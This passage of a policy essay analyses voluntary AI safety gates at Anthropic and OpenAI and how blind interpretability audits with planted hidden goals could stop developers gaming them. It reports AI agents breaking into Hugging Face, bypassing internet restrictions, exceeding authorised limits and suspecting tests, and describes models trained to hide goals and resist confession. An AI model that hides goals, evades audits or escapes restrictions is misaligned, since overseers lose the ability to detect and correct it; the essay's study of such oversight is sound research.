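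Anthropic's record fits this pattern. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold for weapons, so it switched on the safeguards, which were ready. Karnofsky wrote that nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It had therefore acted on weak evidence, as a cautious company should. He felt the pressure against declaring a threshold crossed at the upper levels, where no safeguards were ready and declaring would have meant stopping. Only someone with access to Anthropic's internal deliberations could know whether its models ever came close enough to those levels for the pressure to change a verdict.

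### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky argued that Anthropic had always been free to revise its RSP, and that he had never expected one company to pause while others went ahead. He regretted that people had come to see the policy as a commitment Anthropic could not back out of, and accepted that the company was responsible for that impression.

One of Karnofsky's critics wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP did bind the company, often to reassure him about other promises that had turned out to be vague. Another thought that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the commitment to pause, which many of them regarded as the whole point. This critic added that people had made career decisions based on that commitment. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that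 he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

Anthropic's own documents strengthen the critics' case. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was adopting "unilaterally". The 2023 RSP included a plan to manage the company's finances so it could afford a pause. It allowed an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

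GovAI describes how the exception grew. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, but would then also have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not use this exception in 2026. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and less careful ones take over, had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

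The written promise was weaker than people believed, and weaker still from late 2024. If any of this was safety-washing, I think it was mainly overstatement before the rewrite. For more than two years, Anthropic benefited from a widespread belief that it would stop on its own, and did too little to correct it. The rewrite made its public position more accurate.

GovAI's first reaction was "rather negative", but it reached a similar view. Its researchers thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They were less worried than others because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They thought it would have been worse to keep the commitment and then use the exception, because that would have given Anthropic an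 incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They concluded that it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave promises in place that nobody will follow.

They also complained that Anthropic would still largely be "grading its own homework". They said it could have made some easy promises unconditionally, such as requiring board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability, and that it should have been pushing harder for regulation if it really believed that no company could act alone. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, and GovAI worried that some would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding the new reports.

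The original argument for gates also became weaker. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, a commenter who appears to be Hubinger agreed that people should now put less weight on the case for RSPs. He wrote that the case had always depended on governments turning the policies into law, and that this had become extremely unlikely.

### OpenAI at the Critical level

OpenAI's equivalent of the RSP is its *Preparedness Framework*, which has two thresholds, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had added a similar exception six months earlier. Google DeepMind had also written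 in its *Frontier Safety Framework* in February 2025 that its compliance might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. All three companies had therefore allowed themselves to relax their commitments because of competition before any of them had much need to.

OpenAI does not appear to have used its exception when GPT-6 Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development if a model reached that level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, a few weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

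More pauses followed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that for two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first model to reach the Critical level, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

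I think OpenAI showed real restraint. It could have disputed the evidence, as companies usually can, but it announced that a model had reached the highest level in its framework. The pauses delayed valuable work while it was racing competitors. But they lasted weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when to end them. It also restarted the big training run four days before declaring that the model had crossed the threshold, and it made that declaration only when it was ready to release the model with safeguards it considered adequate.

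Anthropic had done much the same with Opus 4, announcing the ASL-3 threshold and the safeguards on the day of release. In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction, and added safeguards as a precaution while it kept testing. In one sense this is how such policies should work, because approaching a threshold gave each company a reason to prepare its safeguards. But none of the three has yet declared that a model crossed a threshold whose requirements the company could not meet.

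### Models held back without a rule

Some of the most expensive decisions had little to do with written thresholds. Anthropic gave up revenue in April 2026 by withholding Mythos Preview from general release because it was too good at finding security flaws. Two months earlier, as GovAI noted, the company had removed all mention of cyber operations from its main safety policy, the RSP. The 2023 version had required experts to test any ASL-3 model for catastrophic misuse in cybersecurity before release, but from October 2024 the policy listed cyber operations only as a capability to keep under assessment.

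OpenAI went further in September. It paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead connected the pause with earlier incidents. OpenAI committed to resuming only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

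A few days later, OpenAI decided not to go ahead with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but changed its mind because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Unlike the earlier pauses, this one kept a product off the market, and it was based on OpenAI's own tests of the model's behaviour. Self-interest probably helped. After a summer in which its agents had attacked other organisations, another accident could have hurt OpenAI more than a late release. The restraint was still real, but this suggests that a company without those recent incidents might have released the model.

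### Which behaviour to expect at an interpretability gate

In the cases where a company held back a model or stopped training, there was evidence of a specific danger. Agents had broken into a website, or a model had found flaws in widely used software or ignored its limits in a test. An interpretability gate would sometimes produce similar evidence. If Larch's search had found a hidden goal in the model it wanted to release, I would expect Larch to act roughly as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, particularly if many employees knew about the finding and could foresee the bad publicity.

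But a gate also has to stop a developer that has found no problem and can't show that it would have found one if it existed. The nearest precedents are Anthropic's upper thresholds. They were hard to measure, their requirements were mostly unspecified, nobody knew how to meet them quickly, and Anthropic assessed itself. An interpretability gate written by a developer today would probably share all of these features. Anthropic openly rewrote the rule before it had to declare that it had reached a threshold that would have forced it to stop. This is what I would most expect a company that takes safety fairly seriously to do at an interpretability gate.

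The change to the security standard suggests that a developer whose interpretability tools met most of a requirement eight days before release would be strongly tempted to remove the rest and call the change a clarification. The developer might sincerely consider the revision minor and might publish the new wording, but readers would have to compare the two versions to see what had changed.

These episodes contain little misleading evidence, which is what critics of gates worry about most. That may be because the companies controlled their own rules. A developer that can change the standard has no need to fake a result. If the law fixed the standard, the developer would lose that option and might behave more like Volkswagen. The record of voluntary policies is therefore a better guide to voluntary gates than to compulsory ones.

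In March, Larch had found no hidden goal in its real model, but its tools had missed four of the ten hidden goals its staff had planted. No one outside the company had been harmed. If Larch had written its own gate, Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 would be a better guide to what Larch would do next than OpenAI's in September.

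## Can a gate make honest research the cheaper way through?

A developer held up at a gate will compare the cost of each way to pass it. In the worked example, honest research cost $7bn, mostly from delay, while a package of selected demonstrations cost $0.05bn but might fail. The gate's designer can change that comparison by changing the standard of evidence, the judge or the consequence. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead tried setting public safety goals, and missing them does not delay any model.

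### Flaws that somebody else planted

Selected demonstrations are persuasive because the developer can leave out the failures. A blind test like Larch's prevents this because the judge counts the failures too. In March, Larch could have written an impressive case study about each of the six goals it found, but its judges would still have seen a score of six out of ten.

Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would please a reward model, the automated grader that scores answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send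 it prompts.

The successful teams could also search the training data for clues, so the game didn't test interpretability alone. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a rerun with AI investigators in place of people. Interpretability tools and a training-data search tool were both key to winning. One investigator used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. A single investigator solved the game 13% of the time, and running many in parallel and combining their findings raised that to 42%. Larch's test is stricter because its team may use only the copies' internals.

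A gate needs to limit retakes or pool the results of all attempts, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If Larch's tools found 60% of planted goals on average, they would have about a 5% chance of finding at least nine out of ten on a single test. If Larch could take a fresh test every month, it would have about a 25% chance of passing at least once in six months.

A blind test also needs some clean models, because otherwise an investigator could get a perfect score by reporting a flaw in every model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, which tested the kind of audit that Anthropic runs before releases. A person working with an AI investigator caught all three saboteurs and cleared both clean models. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and three is a tiny sample. A method that catches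 such models only 37% of the time would still catch all three about once in 20 tries.

The developer should not plant the flaws itself either. AuditBench is a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some by training on documents that described the behaviour and others by training on conversations that showed it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator's success rate, averaged over the tools they tried, was 51.3% on the easiest combination of planting method and confession training and 22.2% on the hardest. A developer could therefore more than double its score by choosing how to plant the flaws, without improving its tools. The investigator could also make ten guesses about each model and needed only one to be right, which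 is reasonable for comparing tools but would be too generous at a gate.

### Whether a pass carries over to flaws nobody planted

Larch's engineers might reach nine goals out of ten with a tool that only detects a trace left by planting. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead examines behaviour that nobody had planted. In 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, saying the result would be between 2 and 9 when the true range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

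The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI predictor whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some predictors were given only the conversation, while others could also use one of three kinds of tool, including SAEs, for reading the model's internal activity. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, but none helped here. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and even after another AI system tried overnight to improve how the predictor used the tools.

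Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A planted secret tends to show up inside the model as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so an investigator can search for whatever doesn't belong. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the conversation, and the investigator needs to know how it led to the mistake. One of the tools describes internal activity in plain English, but its descriptions included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the model's behaviour.

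Blind tests still have some use. A real hidden goal might be more like a planted one than like a mistake about names, because it too would be absent from the conversation. The researchers also had to exclude steering, since changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict. But a goal that emerged gradually over a long training run might leave a fainter trace than a goal planted in a short run, so nine out of ten is weaker evidence about the real model than it looks.

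A gate could add a test on unplanted behaviour, in which the developer predicts the effect of edits and the judge then makes them. The judge would need no special access to find the right answers, and Karvonen and colleagues could investigate a behaviour for about $1–2. But the test is open to Hubinger's objection that a developer can learn to predict a model without understanding it. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour, and the predictions improved considerably. A different model trained on the same records predicted those effects just as well, which suggests that the skill came from practice rather than insight into the model's internals.

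### Making interpretability beat a simpler method

Another safeguard is to give the same blind test to a team that can't examine the models' internals. In AuditBench, an AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified 35.5% of the hidden behaviours. The best tool, which didn't use the models' internals either, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text instead of in the chat format where it had learned to hide the behaviour.

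Interpretability tools helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, tools that read or changed the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it slightly. SAEs had one marked success, in a group of models that opposed AI regulation. The investigator noticed this opposition in 8 of 16 attempts with SAEs, compared with 1 of 16 by chatting alone and 15 of 16 with the plain-text tool.

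These figures may understate how much interpretability can help experts, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often ignored its tools or failed to draw the right conclusion from their output. In one case the SAE pointed to competitive programming, which was directly relevant, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles.

If Larch's team and a team without access to the internals each find nine goals, the test doesn't show that interpretability contributed anything. The public may not care, because any method that finds hidden goals is welcome, but Larch could no longer present the result as proof that it understands its models. Crediting only the flaws that the simpler methods missed would also make it pointless to relabel ordinary testing as interpretability. The judge would have to choose and pay the comparison team, since Larch would benefit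 from a weak one.

The flaws would have to be hard enough to find that tools had room to improve, but today's tools might then fail. On AuditBench's hardest models, no tool beat simply chatting with the model by more than 2.1 percentage points. A gate based on those models would probably stay closed for some time, and its designers would have to decide whether they would accept that.

### A judge who is hard to fool

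When the package of demonstrations had a 30% chance of satisfying the judge, it took a penalty of about $2.9bn to deter the developer. Suppose an independent judge with a blind test reduces that chance to 5%. With *F* for the penalty, in billions of dollars, the two routes cost the same when

0.05 + 0.95 × (7 + *F*) = 7,

which gives *F* ≈ 0.3. A penalty of about $0.3bn is less than three weeks of delay. If the judge took a month over each submission and the research had to stop in the meantime, the wait alone would be enough to deter the developer. Regulators would find a penalty of that size much easier to impose than one of $2.9bn.

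A judge who depends on the developer has the opposite effect. If an auditor's wish to be hired again raises the chance of passing weak evidence to 50%, the necessary penalty is $6.9bn. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found good evidence that this kind of dependence matters. They studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own. Many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. An auditor of interpretability would be harder to recheck, because nobody can remeasure how well a model is understood the way they can remeasure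 emissions.

Anthropic has good rules for choosing outside reviewers. It bars anyone with a financial interest in the company and teams that depend entirely on working with companies like it, and it wants reviewers to publish their findings. But it guarantees a review only if both a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public risk report leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. Reviewers can criticise a decision to release a model, but they can't block it.

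Criticism can still improve safety work when the reviewers have no power to stop anything. Anthropic says two teams reviewed a pilot risk report, and both accepted its conclusion about the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The company revised its account of the dangers and changed its training to make models' written reasoning more faithful, though it was free to ignore the reviewers.

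Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose a larger role for outside experts. Regulators would make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, and would halt development if the experts found the justifications inadequate. The proposal was written for tests of dangerous capabilities, but it suits a blind test well. Larch would have to defend the assumption that its planted goals resemble goals that arise in ordinary training, and the findings of Karvonen and colleagues would make that difficult. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't yet justify many such assumptions, so a judge who applied their rule strictly would stop a lot of development, including some harmless work.

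### A full stop or graded limits

A closed gate could still let a developer sell a model to a few vetted customers, or sell it with its riskiest abilities switched off. These limits could be lifted as the evidence improves. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in roughly this way, though the reason was its hacking abilities.

Graded limits reduce the cost of each month at the gate. The table recalculates the example for several monthly costs. As before, the developer passes after 24 months if it waits and after 12 if it spends $1bn on research.

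| Cost of each month at the gate | Saving from research, compared with waiting | Penalty needed if weak evidence passes 30% of the time | Penalty needed if it passes 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5bn (full stop) | $5bn | $2.9bn | $0.3bn |
| $0.25bn | $2bn | $1.6bn | $0.16bn |
| $0.1bn | $0.2bn | $0.9bn | $0.06bn |
| $0.05bn | None (waiting is $0.4bn cheaper) | $0.4bn | $0.01bn |

Milder limits weaken both motives, but the motive to do research disappears first. At $0.05bn a month, the developer would rather wait than pay for research. Without a penalty, though, it would still submit the package of demonstrations, which is so cheap that even a small saving in time justifies it. A gate with mild limits therefore still needs a serious penalty for misleading evidence.

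The argument for graded limits is that they are more likely to last. In the original example, a developer that gave the gate a one in five chance of holding expected to save $0.2bn by doing research. The third row of the table shows the same saving for a gate that is certain to hold but costs a fifth as much per month. A company or government that would abandon a full stop under pressure might enforce a milder limit. American officials did something similar with exhaust limits in the 1970s, when they postponed the final target but imposed interim ones.

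But graded limits don't suit every danger. Restricting customer access helps against misuse, because fewer people can ask the model for something harmful. It helps much less against a model with a hidden goal, which could do its worst damage inside the company, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. To address that danger, the limits would have to cover the developer's own use of the model, which would burden the developer much more.

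### Anthropic's public goals

When Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, it introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company promises to report publicly on whether it meets them, but missing a goal doesn't require it to delay a model. Anthropic (2026) hopes that publishing the goals will act as a forcing function, as it believes the ASL-3 commitment did. All full-time employees receive the unredacted version, so they can notice missed goals that outsiders can't.

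Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the original wording of "Upholding Claude's Constitution", a goal named after the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. As part of this goal, Anthropic aimed to have interpretability add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" to its alignment assessments by 1 October 2026. It had only "moderate confidence" of achieving this, and warned that interpretability work on a new model might take longer than the time available before its release.

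On 19 October, Anthropic retired the whole goal. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards included evidence from it. It also admitted testing its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It didn't say whether interpretability had added meaningful signal, although it could have made a decent case that it had, since its researchers had found an unspoken suspicion of being tested in Mythos Preview. Anthropic set no new dated goal for alignment, saying it wanted more time to think about which goals work best.

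Anthropic did much better on a different goal, which was to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It had "moderate confidence" in this goal too. It finished in early October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with the best human attack on eight questions about biological weapons, for each of three generations of its classifiers. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounty hunters.

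The jailbreak goal was easier to assess because it included an opponent to test against. "Meaningful signal" had no score or comparison, so Anthropic could have declared either success or failure on the same evidence. Jailbreaks are also easier to measure, which may be partly why Anthropic wrote the better test for them.

Goals like these have an advantage over a gate. If missing a goal delays nothing, even a $0.05bn package of misleading evidence is a waste of money, and the developer is freer to admit a shortfall, as Anthropic did in October. Such goals also fit Karnofsky's finding that people work hardest towards targets that are ambitious but achievable. GovAI thinks the Roadmap makes it easier to judge how realistic Anthropic's plans are and how much progress it is making.

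An obvious objection is that Anthropic both sets the goals and grades them. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could at least commit a minimum of staff or money to each goal. Zvi Mowshowitz expected the Roadmap to have some influence, but argued that the new policy rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic withdrew the interpretability goal 18 days after the deadline without saying whether it had met the central part, which supports his argument. It didn't cite difficulty as its reason, though, and it may yet explain more, because its policy requires the next risk report to discuss changes to the Roadmap and any missed goals.

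Anthropic could answer much of this objection without agreeing to a halt. It could promise that, by a certain date, outsiders will use several methods to plant flaws in copies of its latest model. The outsiders would then publish how many flaws its interpretability team found and how many a team without access to the model's internals found. Evaluators who work inside AI companies could run the test, and Anthropic already plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how to fund them and protect their independence. A bad score would embarrass Anthropic but wouldn't keep a model off the market, so the company would have much less reason to cheat than Larch had in March.
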